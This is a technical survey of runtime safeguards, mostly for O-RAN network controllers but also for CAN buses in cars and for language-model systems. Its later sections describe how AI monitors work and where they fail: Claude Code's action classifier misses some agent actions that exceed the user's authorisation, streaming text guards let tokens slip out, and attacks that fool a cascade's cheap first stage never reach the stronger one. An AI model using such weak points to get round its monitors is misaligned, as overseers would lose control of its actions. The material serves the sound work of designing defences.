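Some faults consist of commands that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose an energy-saving xApp lowers a cell's power by 0.1 dB every minute, and a gate allows changes of up to 1 dB. The gate accepts all 60 commands in an hour, and the cell ends up transmitting at a quarter of its original power. A minimum power level in the gate would eventually stop the decline, but a side-car that tracks the trend can raise an alarm much sooner.

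A good decision can also become a bad one without any new command. Switching off a cell at 2 a.m. may be sensible until a delayed train arrives, and a gate that checks the command only once, when it is issued, would miss the change. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each accepted decision and monitoring whether they still hold. In this example, the recorded assumption would be that the neighbouring cells have enough spare capacity.

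### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Conflicts between xApps are the most studied problem of this kind in O-RAN. The O-RAN Alliance divides them into three types. The examples in the table come from Wadud and colleagues.

| Type | Example | Can a check catch it before the action? |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct:** xApps request incompatible values for the same parameter | One xApp lowers a cell's handover offset to move phones away, while another raises it to prevent early handovers | Yes, by comparing the requests |
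| **Indirect:** xApps change different parameters with a known shared effect | One xApp tilts an antenna and another changes the handover offset, and both changes move the boundary between cells | Yes, if someone has recorded the connection |
| **Implicit:** an xApp harms another's results through an unknown connection | An energy-saving xApp switches off part of a cell's spectrum, and another xApp's users lose throughput | Usually not, because it appears only as a drop in performance |

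*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts in the O-RAN specification as hard to understand. In practice, the difference depends mostly on what the operator knows. Once an engineer has traced the lost throughput to the energy-saving xApp and recorded the connection, the same conflict counts as indirect, and a check can test for it in advance.

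Catching a conflict in advance also requires the commands to pass through the check. The O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source O-RAN software, describes a conflict manager that an xApp can query for guidance before sending a command. This is useful for xApps that work correctly, but it offers no protection if a faulty or malicious one sends commands without querying the manager.

A monitor in one RIC can also miss some conflicts. *COMIX* (2025) points out that xApps in different RICs can conflict when they control neighbouring base stations, and that an xApp can contradict the policy of a slower rApp. Detecting either conflict requires data from more than one controller.

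### What the conflict experiments found

Sinha and colleagues produced conflicts between xApps on real equipment with five phones and three slices. One xApp gave each slice about a third of the cell's capacity and adjusted the shares every few seconds. Another guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the cell's capacity. No slice ever had a share that large, and the three guarantees added up to 120%.

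In a 17-minute run, the detector recorded 147 direct conflicts, where a phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's share, and 49 indirect ones, where the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity. Every round of guarantees broke the limit in all three slices and the limit for the cell, so there were three direct conflicts for every indirect one. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The counts therefore reflect the test schedule and are a poor guide to how often xApps would conflict in a real network.

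The detector found all 196 of these conflicts by doing arithmetic on the commands. An inline gate could have done the same arithmetic before any command went out, so a side-car offers no advantage in detecting conflicts this simple.

The team also recorded 11 "implicit" conflicts, where a slice's share changed at least four times within a set period. Sinha and colleagues warn that ordinary traffic changes could have caused these swings, but they did not show that the two xApps were responsible. This is disappointing, since implicit conflicts are the strongest reason for having a side-car and are also the least studied type in the survey.

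A side-car also has to determine whether a conflict warrants intervention. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates a coverage xApp that requests more transmit power and an energy-saving xApp that requests less. After a detector reports a conflict, the method predicts the signal strength in the next half-second cycle and adds a margin based on its past prediction errors.

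In their worked example, one xApp requests a 1 dB increase and the other a 1 dB decrease, so the predicted signal stays the same. The signal must not fall below −95 dBm (values closer to zero are stronger), and the margin is 3.36 dB.

- **Tolerate:** at −91.64 dBm or above, even a prediction that is wrong by the full margin leaves enough signal, so both commands go through.
- **Mitigate:** below −98.36 dBm, the signal is too weak even if the prediction is too low by the full margin. The method allows the increase and limits or blocks the decrease.
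- **Defer:** between these levels, it allows the increase, holds back the decrease and waits for the next report. If the result is still unclear after a set number of cycles, it mitigates.

In a simulated network with 13 base stations and 117 users, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. Energy efficiency was only 2.6% better than with no conflict handling. The method also needs a tested prediction model for each pair of parameter and measurement, which an operator won't have for an implicit conflict.

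### An acknowledged command may have no effect

After a side-car rolls back a setting, it still has to check whether the rollback worked, because an acknowledgement does not show this. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, all 1,035 commands reached the base station without a timeout. The base station rejected only 11, because they used outdated phone identifiers, and accepted every command that set a slice's share.

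Those shares were supposed to be hard limits, but slices exceeded them in 13% of measurements during a period of lighter load and 39% during a busier one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that this version of the base-station software treats the limit as a weight when it divides capacity.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the team estimated radio use from data throughput and an assumed cell capacity, which could be wrong. But the commands did have some effect, since a slice's measured use rose by an average of 7 percentage points in the cycle after its share was increased by 5. A monitor that checked use against the limit would have found the fault, which a check on only the direction of change would have missed.

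The check also takes much longer than the acknowledgement. In this experiment, acknowledgements usually came back within about a millisecond, while a full control cycle took about 3.7 seconds. Any rollback that depends on the measured outcome has to allow for that wait.

A change in the measurements may also have another cause. Suppose throughput drops by 20% after a command, but by 15% in a similar cell that received no command. The command probably explains only about 5 percentage points of the drop. Statisticians call this comparison difference-in-differences. According to the survey by Wadud and colleagues, Riggio (2026) combines it with other tests to rank the rApp actions that might have caused a change. When the evidence cannot separate them, the method reports shared responsibility, which fits the evidence better than attributing the change to the most recent command.

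Few researchers have worked on this stage. Of the 106 papers in the survey, only five deal mainly with verifying outcomes and finding their causes.

### Detecting a signalling storm near its source

How quickly a monitor can raise an alarm depends heavily on where it gets its copy. One example is detecting a signalling storm, in which many phones, or an attacker imitating them, send connection requests faster than the network can process them.

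A phone that requests a connection starts a timer, which the network sets to between 8 and 64 ms. If no answer comes in that time, the attempt fails. For legitimate phones to connect during a storm, a safeguard has to act before their timers run out.

In *RAID*, Rouili, Xiao and colleagues compared running the detector in a pipeline that imitates an xApp on the near-real-time RIC with running it on a programmable switch. The switch is on the link between the base station's distributed units, which handle radio scheduling, and its central unit, which processes connection requests. The switch runs a small random forest, a set of decision trees that vote.

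| Requests per second | RIC pipeline, median | RIC pipeline, P99.9 | Switch, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.3 ms | 100 ms | 3.4 µs |
| 30,000 | 63.9 ms | 250 ms | 3.4 µs |
| 50,000 | 176 ms | 800 ms | 3.5 µs |

The RIC pipeline's median time was almost twice the shortest timer even at the lowest load, and nearly three times the longest timer at the highest load. The RIC's accuracy also fell from about 95% to 82.4% as load increased, while the switch's stayed at about 94.5%. A side-car on the RIC would therefore be slowest and least accurate during the worst storms.

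However, the 3.4 µs figure looks too low. Rouili and colleagues define the delay as the time from a flow's first packet to its classification, and the classifier needs six packets to reach its best accuracy. At 50,000 requests a second, packets arrive 20 µs apart on average, so six of them take about 100 µs even if they all belong to one flow. The 3.4 µs is probably just the switch's processing time. The wait would be longer with several flows, but 100 µs is far below the 8 ms timer.

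The RIC figures also come from the team's imitation of a RIC, which ran close to the limits of its hardware at the highest load. A better implementation might be several times faster, but it would still have to send each message to a separate server and wait for a processor there, so it is unlikely to come close to the switch's speed.

The switch is an inline safeguard because it drops requests before they reach the central unit. Most of its speed comes from its position and hardware. An identical switch on a tap could classify the requests just as quickly, but it would have to signal another device to block them.

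Moving the detector even closer to the phones might not help, because an attacker can spread a storm over many distributed units so that each one receives a normal-looking number of requests. The storm is visible only where the links meet, which is why Rouili and colleagues put their detector there.

The detector's position close to the radio traffic also limits what it can identify. Rouili and colleagues group packets by network address and port, so they can trace a storm to a distributed unit but not to a phone. Blocking that flow may also cut off legitimate phones behind the same unit, and the attacking phones can try again. A side-car in the core network would be slower, but it could use permanent subscriber identities to find the attacking phones, so a long attack would justify having both.

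### How long an intrusion-detection xApp takes

Many attacks do not require an answer within 8 ms. Yu and Kim tested an xApp that classifies network records as normal or as part of an attack, aiming for an answer within one second. They ran it on a virtual machine with six processors and sent it batches of increasing size.

Two of their neural networks took about 600 ms for 80,000 records, and a third took about 850 ms. The fourth, a transformer, ran out of resources at about 20,000 records. Dividing 600 ms by 80,000 gives a capacity figure of 7.5 µs per record. Each record still waits about 600 ms, because no result comes back until the whole batch is finished.

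The times include packing the data, sending it to the model and returning the answer, but not collecting the data or responding to an attack. If measurements arrive once a second, an attack could run for up to 1.6 seconds before the xApp reports it. Such omissions are common. *SoK* reviewed 139 groups of papers and found that 50 claim a decision engine fits a control loop or time budget, but only 4 of those support the claim with a matching measurement.

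The accuracy figures should be treated more cautiously than the timing figures. Yu and Kim report F1 scores of about 0.99 (1 is perfect) on radio measurements. But the timestamp was one of the most useful inputs, and the dataset stores normal traffic and each type of attack separately, so a model could score well by learning when each recording was made. On network traffic, the model they recommend scored 0.95 overall but only 0.63 on probes, in which an attacker scans for weak points. Probes often come before the main attack, so an early warning would be most valuable at that stage.

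### Stopping a message halfway in a car

In most cars, the computers that control the brakes, steering and engine share a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. Every computer on the bus receives every message, called a frame, so a detector connected to the bus gets its own copy without a separate tap. Ordinary CAN frames carry an identifier for the type of message but no proof of who sent it. A compromised entertainment system on the same bus could therefore send forged speed readings.

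At a common speed of 500 kbit/s, each bit takes 2 µs. A standard frame with eight bytes of data has 108 bits and takes 216 µs, or up to 264 µs with the extra bits that CAN inserts to keep the computers synchronised. A passive detector usually receives the frame from its CAN chip when the frame is complete, which is also when the brake controller receives it, so the detector could not report the frame before delivery even if it took no time to analyse it.

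Many detectors check timing, because most frames follow a fixed schedule. If a speed reading normally comes every 10 ms and one arrives 3 ms after the last, the detector can raise an alarm immediately. An attacker who silences the real sender and copies its schedule is harder to catch. In 2016 Kyong-Tak Cho and Kang Shin showed that tiny differences between the computers' clocks can reveal such an attacker, but measuring them takes many frames.

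A late alarm can still be useful, because an attacker usually has to send forged frames repeatedly to have much effect while the real sender keeps transmitting correct values. If the forged frames come from another part of the car's network, a gateway between the two parts can block the rest once the alarm is raised.

Some designs stop the first forged frame as well. In 2012 Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues proposed that each computer watch for frames that carry its identifier but that it did not send. When it finds one, it sends CAN's standard error signal, six bits that override whatever is on the wire. All the receivers then discard the unfinished frame.

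The receivers accept a frame at the second-to-last bit. The identifier is complete after 12 bits, which leaves about 188 µs to recognise the forgery and interrupt it. A detector that also reads the data has only about 46 µs. It also needs hardware that can read individual bits as they arrive, which ordinary CAN chips do not pass on to software.

This detector works while the frame is being transmitted, so it can stop a forged frame from taking effect without ever delaying a genuine one. The same approach can work for other actions that take a while to complete, if the safeguard can cancel them partway through.

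False alarms are much more dangerous in a detector that destroys frames than in one that only reports. After an error, the sender automatically tries again, and each failed attempt adds 8 to its error counter. When the counter reaches 256, after 32 failures in a row, the sender disconnects itself from the bus, which takes roughly 10 ms or less if the bus is otherwise quiet. A detector that keeps misjudging genuine frames from the brake controller could therefore cut it off, so the design needs a firm limit on how many frames in a row the detector may destroy.

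## Combining a fast gate with a slower observer

Many designs combine a small inline gate, which checks every command against stored limits, with a slower side-car that analyzes traffic in the background and changes those limits. Belter and Głąbowski propose this division for network control. Checks that must finish before execution run synchronously, and the results of deeper analysis apply to later decisions.

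The gate's limits are therefore always a little out of date, and a designer needs to know by how much.

### How long an old limit stays in force

Suppose a gate allows at most 50 handovers a second into any one cell. A hardware fault then leaves one cell able to take only 10 a second safely. The old cap stays in force until the observer detects the change and sends the gate a new one.

| Step | Reports every second | Reports every 100 ms |
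|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next report | up to 1,000 ms | up to 100 ms |
| Report travels to the observer | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Observer analyses the cell's load | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| New cap reaches the gate | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| **Old cap stays in force** | **1,215 ms** | **315 ms** |
| Handovers the old cap allows in that time | about 61 | about 16 |
| Handovers the cell can safely take | about 12 | about 3 |

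The excess is (old cap − safe cap) × update delay, or about 49 handovers with the slow reports and 13 with the fast ones. Turned around, the same formula gives the highest cap that the gate should start with:

starting cap ≤ safe cap + tolerable excess / update delay.

If the cell can absorb 20 extra handovers, the starting cap should be at most 26 a second with the slow reports and 73 with the fast ones. The same gate with a cap of 50 is therefore fine in the network with fast reports but too loose in the one with slow reports.

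The observer can also bring an overload back by restoring the old cap too soon. Tightening the cap lowers the cell's load, so the cell looks healthy even if the fault remains. The observer should therefore loosen the cap slowly, and only once it has separate evidence of a repair. It should be free to tighten the cap, but the operator should set a ceiling on how far it can loosen it. An attacker who fools the observer can then slow the network down but can't remove its protection.

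### OCUDU's three timing contracts

The OCUDU base-station platform combines fast checks with slow observers, and its gate has only microseconds to act. O'Shea and colleagues define three classes of application, which are three places to put a learned application, each with its own timing contract. The safeguard is the host, the base station's own program. It validates what the application produces and keeps its conventional method available.

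| | Where the learned application runs | Time limit | What happens if it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Inside the radio receiver, usually on a graphics processor (GPU) | 100 µs to estimate the radio channel, 150 µs to replace more of the receiver | The host uses the result anyway |
| Class B | Inside the scheduler, as a direct call | 100 µs, including the host's checks | The host keeps its conventional decision |
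| Class C | As an observer, in the same program, another process or another machine | None | The observer misses data and the host carries on |

Class C provides the slower observer. The host publishes a snapshot of the radio signal in each slot and never waits for a reader. One authorised observer may send back a map of interference, and the scheduler uses it to avoid the affected frequencies, typically within a few slots. Four slots would take 2 ms, compared with more than a second in the handover example.

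The host matches each of these maps to a record of the snapshot it came from, and treats a map from an unauthorised observer as a violation. Every map also has an expiry time, after which the scheduler ignores it. In the handover example, ignoring an expired cap of 10 would bring back the cap of 50, so the gate should instead return to a value that is safe without an observer.

An observer that never blocks the control loop can still use processor time. For a wide cell with four antenna ports, copying the snapshot with the main processor takes roughly 50 to 100 µs per slot, or up to a fifth of the slot. O'Shea and colleagues recommend copying with the GPU for base stations that run several cells.

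### Skip, discard or roll back

In Class B, the scheduler works out its conventional decision before it calls the learned application, so the fallback already exists when the risky part begins. The host then enforces the deadline at three checkpoints:

1. **Before the call:** if too little time remains, the host skips the call.
2. **After the application answers:** if the answer is late or invalid, the host discards it.
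3. **After the host applies the answer:** if this step has run past the deadline, the host rolls back everything it applied.

The conventional decision stands in all three cases. The rollback does not affect transmissions because the radio has not yet acted on the changes. A single forbidden value invalidates the whole answer. The operator can also limit what an application may change, for example by letting it adjust a phone's transmission rate only within a set distance of the rate the host chose.

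No checkpoint runs during the call, so if an application took 5 ms to answer, the scheduler would lose ten slots before the second checkpoint discarded the answer. The 100 µs limit therefore controls which answers take effect, but doesn't guarantee that the application returns control to the scheduler within that time. O'Shea and colleagues say that the host can't safely interrupt the application partway through a call, and advise operators to run software with unproven timing as a separate Class C process.

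Class A works differently because the host can't cancel GPU work once it has started. Before any of the application's code runs, the host checks that the job fits the sizes the application supports. If it doesn't fit, or the application can't start its GPU work, the conventional receiver takes the job immediately. Once the GPU work has started, the host has already committed to using its output, and starting the conventional method then would produce an even later result.

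A late result is also less dangerous here because it usually only delays received data, whereas a late scheduling decision could disturb transmissions that the base station is about to make. If the learned receiver decodes the data wrongly, a checksum normally reveals the error and the phone sends the data again. The host records each late result, and after eight in a row a circuit breaker sends further jobs to the conventional receiver.

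On a 20 MHz cell, the reference receiver finished within 112 µs at P99.9, under its 150 µs limit. At the full width of a 100 MHz cell it needs about 270 µs, so the host's size check keeps those jobs on the conventional path.

### Acting first and checking in parallel

Systems that can't wait for a thorough check but can reverse a mistake can use optimistic execution. They carry out the command immediately, check it in parallel and undo it if it fails the check.

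Suppose a check takes 200 ms, and undoing a change gives users 5 seconds of poor service. If the check rejects one command in 1,000, optimistic execution causes an average of 5 ms of poor service per command, while waiting delays every command by 200 ms. If a delay hurts users as much as poor service of the same length, the two options break even when the check rejects 4% of commands, since 0.2 / 5 = 0.04. A delay often hurts less than poor service, which lowers the break-even point. False alarms count toward the rejection rate, because each one makes the system undo a good change.

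Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake can be catastrophic, and an attacker can raise the share of bad commands at will. Optimistic execution is therefore best for changes whose worst possible outcome is minor.

Undoing a change also takes preparation. Belter and Głąbowski require the system to store the previous state and a reversal procedure for each action. Some actions, such as moving a service to another server, may have no direct reversal, so the system needs a plan for compensating actions. The gate can sometimes substitute an action that is easier to reverse. In an example from Belter and Głąbowski, one controller requests switching off a radio carrier to save energy just as another predicts more traffic, and the safeguard lowers the carrier's power instead.

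Reversing a command that the observer rejects is harder if the controller has issued others since. If the loop runs every 100 ms and the check takes 200 ms, the controller may issue two more commands before the first check finishes. Both will be based on measurements the first command has affected, so the system may have to undo all three. Limiting the number of unchecked commands limits how many may need to be undone.

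### Sending only some actions to the slow check

A system can also decide action by action whether to wait. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, does this in Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes:

| Action | Check before it runs |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, and other tools that change nothing | None |
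| Editing files inside the project | None, because the developer can review the edits through version control |
| Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and everything else | A language model decides whether to allow the action |

The model doesn't check the agent's edits to a script, but it examines the script's contents when the agent tries to run it. This is sensible because a harmful script does no damage until it runs. However, the check doesn't happen if something else runs the script, such as a colleague's build system.

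Users can open a much larger gap themselves by letting Claude Code run certain commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. Some rules covered any Python program, which can do almost anything. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the check.

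An imperfect slow check can still improve on what it replaces. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal approval request. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. But their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that fatigue was a large part of why they missed dangerous commands.

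Routing by urgency is riskier than routing by consequence. A phone that is about to lose its connection can't wait for a digital twin to check the handover, so an operator might let urgent handovers skip that check. Belter and Głąbowski give urgent actions higher priority, and if the safeguard can't resolve a conflict in time, it rejects the lower-priority action and lets the higher-priority one proceed. But urgent actions can also be harmful, and an attacker who falsifies signal readings can make ordinary handovers look urgent.

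The fast gate should therefore still check urgent commands, and the operator should cap how many may skip the slow one. Suppose an xApp issues 100 commands a second, of which two are normally urgent. A cap of five a second leaves room for a burst of urgent commands, and limits an attacker to five commands a second that have passed only the fast gate. The operator's policy should define what counts as urgent, since an xApp that labels its own commands could mark them all urgent to avoid the slow gate. The observer can examine the urgent commands afterwards and lower the cap if they look wrong.

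### Checking text while it streams

A language model generates its answer token by token, and most chat services show the text as the model writes it. If the harm comes from someone reading the text, the gate only has to control its release. The model can keep writing while a check runs, which is as fast as optimistic execution. If the text fails the check, the service deletes it before anyone sees it, so there is nothing to undo.

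Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind in *SentGuard*. While the model writes one sentence, a smaller guard model checks the answer up to the end of the previous sentence, and the user sees only text that has passed. They estimated the added delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, with a guard that takes 36 ms per check.

| Design | Added delay |
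|---|---|
| Check the whole answer once, at the end | 36 ms |
| Stop writing after each piece and check it | 576 ms |
| Check each piece while the model writes the next, at 20 to 160 tokens a second | 36 ms |
| The same at 320 tokens a second | 102.5 ms |

At 160 tokens a second, the model takes 62.5 ms to write a ten-token piece, so the guard always finishes first. At 320 tokens a second, the model takes about 31 ms, and the guard falls slightly behind on every piece.

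The 36 ms is the delay at the end of the answer. At the start, the user waits for the whole first piece, which takes half a second at 20 tokens a second. The estimate also uses the guard's average time, so it leaves out the occasional slow check that would make the text pause.

Averaged over five test sets, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, partly because it checks each answer so often. With 16 independent checks per answer, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check would stop about 7.7% of safe answers. The test sets contain many answers on sensitive subjects, so the guard would probably flag a smaller share of safe answers in everyday conversations.

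A service can avoid the initial wait by showing each token immediately and stopping when the guard objects. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give a formula for how much text then slips out between the guard starting its decision and the service stopping:

extra tokens = max(0, ⌈guard time / time per token⌉ − 1),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Their largest guard took 9.5 ms per decision, and a small language model took 9.8 ms per token, so on average no extra token gets out. With only 0.3 ms to spare, though, a slightly slow decision would let one through. A guard that took 25 ms would let two through every time. Holding back that many tokens would close the gap at the price of a short delay.

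A guard can also intervene earlier by predicting whether the text will become harmful. Kavumba and colleagues trained theirs on unfinished answers. For each, four language models wrote four continuations apiece, and the average harm score of all 16 became the training target. An opening like "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high score before any instructions appear. On 813 unsafe answers, the guard intervened on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. An earlier guard of the same size, which looks for text that is already unsafe, was on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%.

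"On time" here means before the end of the sentence marked unsafe in the test set, so a user could still have read most of that sentence. That may reveal too much if the sentence contains a recipe or a password. The guard also flagged 4.5% of the harmless answers in a test set where those answers were designed to resemble unsafe ones.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers both approaches. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock by default buffers pieces of the answer and scans them before releasing them, which adds some delay. Customers can choose an asynchronous mode instead.

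### Cheap tests that decide what costly ones read

Running a capable guard on every token is expensive. A cascade reduces the cost by giving everything to a cheap test first and sending only the suspicious cases to a better one. The average cost per case is

cost of the cheap test + share sent on × cost of the better test.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed cascades to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their first version, the lighter test used a third as much compute as the better one and sent on about 10% of traffic. If the better test uses 1 unit of compute per case, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the lighter test accounts for 77% of that. Sending on half as many cases would have reduced the total by only about 12%.

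Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the lighter test with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the language model's own internal values. The model has already calculated these values to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the better test. The computation spent on checking falls to about 0.055 of what running the better test on all traffic would take. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving they report.

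| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and convincing. The security ranking is less certain because the four rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. The final system also refuses slightly more real requests than the two before it. At its refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500, including any it should refuse.

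In the final system, a high probe score only sends the case on for further checking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, that uses the probe score alone to decide clear cases. It accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

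When 8% of cases went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If requests are of similar length, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the fiftieth presumably comes from a setting that sends closer to 2%. They tested only users' requests, not the model's answers, and their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

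Adding a second test can also make a gate less safe. Claude Code checks risky actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, and the second reasons carefully about anything the first would block. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true figure after the second stage could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The second stage can't reduce misses, because it sees only actions that the first would block, but it can add to them by releasing a dangerous one.

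In any cascade, an attack that fools the first stage never reaches the second. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe alone judges about 94.5% of traffic, and the better classifier sees only the rest. An operator can look for missed attacks by also sending the classifier a random 1% of the traffic the probe passes, which would raise the classifier's share from 5.5% to about 6.4%. If the classifier starts finding attacks in that sample, the operator can lower the probe's threshold. Rare attacks would take a while to show up. If ten a day got past the probe, the sample would include one about every ten days.

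## Choosing which measurements the safeguard may trust

A safeguard can run in the right place and finish on time but still fail because an attacker controls the data it reads. Encryption and signatures don't always prevent this. Suppose a cell serves 20 phones that each report a signal strength of −90 dBm. An attacker brings in five more phones inside metal boxes, where they receive only −120 dBm. Their reports are accurate and validly signed, so they pass every integrity check, but they lower the cell's average from −90 to −96 dBm. A controller that treats the average as a measure of coverage may then raise the transmit power or move other phones to a neighbouring cell.

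Al-Eryani calls this kind of attacker the truthful adversary. A signature proves who sent a measurement and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the measurement is informative about the other phones in the cell. xApps read such data. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) lists each phone's signal strength and quality among the measurements that handover xApps can request.

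Using the median instead of the average would help here, because the attacker owns only a fifth of the phones and the median would stay at −90 dBm. However, it would also hide a real coverage problem that affects a fifth of the phones.

An attacker can also create real load without falsifying any measurements, in which case a monitor that measures the load gets the correct value. Al-Eryani simulated this by having the attacker's devices start extra sessions in one cell. The monitor switched to the fallback controller correctly every time. The network stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per control period but not with 5, because the fallback could not remove load that fast. A fallback that could remove load faster would have helped, whereas better sensors would not.

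Other attackers send false reports, and they may need very little knowledge to do it. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) tested a learned traffic-light controller that uses queue lengths reported by vehicles. A single vehicle that always reported the longest plausible queue on its own road caused as much delay as one that used a learned copy of the controller.

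### Two histories with the same readings

Al-Eryani's main result assumes that an attacker can write false values on *q* of the monitor's measurement channels and that the monitor doesn't know which ones. The monitor can then reliably tell whether the system is in danger only if it could still do so after losing any 2*q* channels.

The factor of two is surprising, since the attacker controls only *q*, but an example shows where it comes from. Four sensors, two of them controlled by the attacker, measure the load on one cell. The cell becomes unsafe above 100% of capacity, and the fallback should take over at 80%.

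| Sensor | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 75% | 90% | 105% |
| D | 60% | 75% | 90% | 105% |

The load may have risen to 105% while the attacker held A and B at 60%, or it may have stayed at 60% while the attacker falsified C and D. Both explanations require exactly two false sensors and fit the same readings. The attacker has to falsify only two sensors because the true readings from the other two then look as if they could be forged.

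If a monitor receives identical readings when the load is steady and when the cell is overloading, it can raise no alarm in either case without also interrupting a healthy network. More computing power or training data can't remove this limit, so it also applies to learned detectors, such as the one Alimohammadi and colleagues propose for falsified KPMs.

A fifth sensor would settle the question. If it also rises to 105%, the load could be steady only if three sensors were giving false readings, one more than the attacker controls. Any one of the five sensors would still give the load if the other four were lost.

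### The exact condition

In a real network, the sensors are in different cells. But when one cell sheds load, its neighbours pick it up, so a sensor in one cell gradually reveals something about the others. Without random disturbances, Al-Eryani's model is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₖ + *B* *u*ₖ
*y*ₖ = *C* *x*ₖ + *a*ₖ.

Here *x* lists how far each cell's load is from its target, *A* describes how these deviations grow and spread, and *B* describes how the controller's action *u* changes them. The monitor receives the readings *y*, which depend on the loads through *C*. The attacker adds false values *a* to at most *q* channels. The matrix *H* picks out the quantities that matter for safety, and the system is safe while every entry of *Hx* stays within its limit.

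The condition, which Al-Eryani calls the assurance precondition, is that for every choice of 2*q* channels and every change *z* in the state:

if *C* *A*ᵏ *z* is zero on all the other channels for every *k* ≥ 0, then *Hz* = 0.

A change that never shows up in the remaining channels once those 2*q* channels are removed must not affect safety. Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety against every such attack when the monitor interrupts only outside its trigger set (the states in which a Simplex system lets the learned controller run).

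The proof assumes noiseless measurements and an immediate reaction. The "only if" half also assumes that the attacker can influence the learned controller enough to push the system in the invisible direction. In a six-cell model with only one or two actuators, the controller couldn't push the loads in that direction, so the attacker couldn't exploit the blind spot.

Control theorists already had a stricter version of this rule for estimating the entire state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) shows that the full state cannot be estimated reliably once an attacker controls half the sensors, as in the four-sensor example. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the same 2*q* requirement for the full state. A weaker condition is enough for a monitor, which only has to compute *Hx*. *Safety of Linear Systems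 under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) had already proved that a similar condition on the safety-relevant quantities is enough for a safety filter to work.

### Six cells in a ring

Al-Eryani applied the condition to six cells arranged in a ring. The monitor has eight input channels. Six each carry a load estimate for one cell, based on reports from phones, and two carry counters computed inside base stations, such as the number of admitted connections. If the load in every cell matters, this system tolerates only one corrupted channel.

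The weakness comes from the ring's symmetry. Suppose the loads in cells 1 to 6 differ from their targets by 0, +10, +10, 0, −10 and −10 percentage points. The effects of cells 2 and 6 on cell 1 cancel, so cell 1 stays at its target. Cell 4 stays at its target for the same reason. If the two counters are in cells 1 and 4, neither will register the pattern, which appears only in the phone-based estimates for the other four cells. An attacker who falsifies two of those four estimates can make a safe and an unsafe history look identical, as in the four-sensor example.

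The result improves if the safety condition covers less.

| What has to stay within its limit | Corrupted channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| The load in every cell | 1 |
| The load in three cells, adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| The load in one cell, or in two on opposite sides | 2 |
| The total load of all six cells | 3 |

The pattern above adds up to zero, so it can't push the total load over a limit. It also doesn't change the load on cells 1 and 4, which is why a condition on those two is easier to monitor. But a limit on the total would allow one cell to be badly overloaded while its neighbours are idle. An operator should adopt a weaker condition only if it describes what the network needs.

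Trusting the counters improves the result much more. The figures so far allow for corruption in any channel, including the counters, but an attacker who controls only phones can't write to a counter inside a base station. The next table therefore treats the counters as trusted, and again requires every cell to stay within its limit.

| Counters | Tolerated if any channel may be corrupt | Tolerated if only phone-based channels may be corrupt |
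|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

Trusting three counters raises the tolerable number from two to six, which is every phone-based channel in the model. The jump is sudden because the monitor can then calculate all six loads from the counters alone and ignore the phones.

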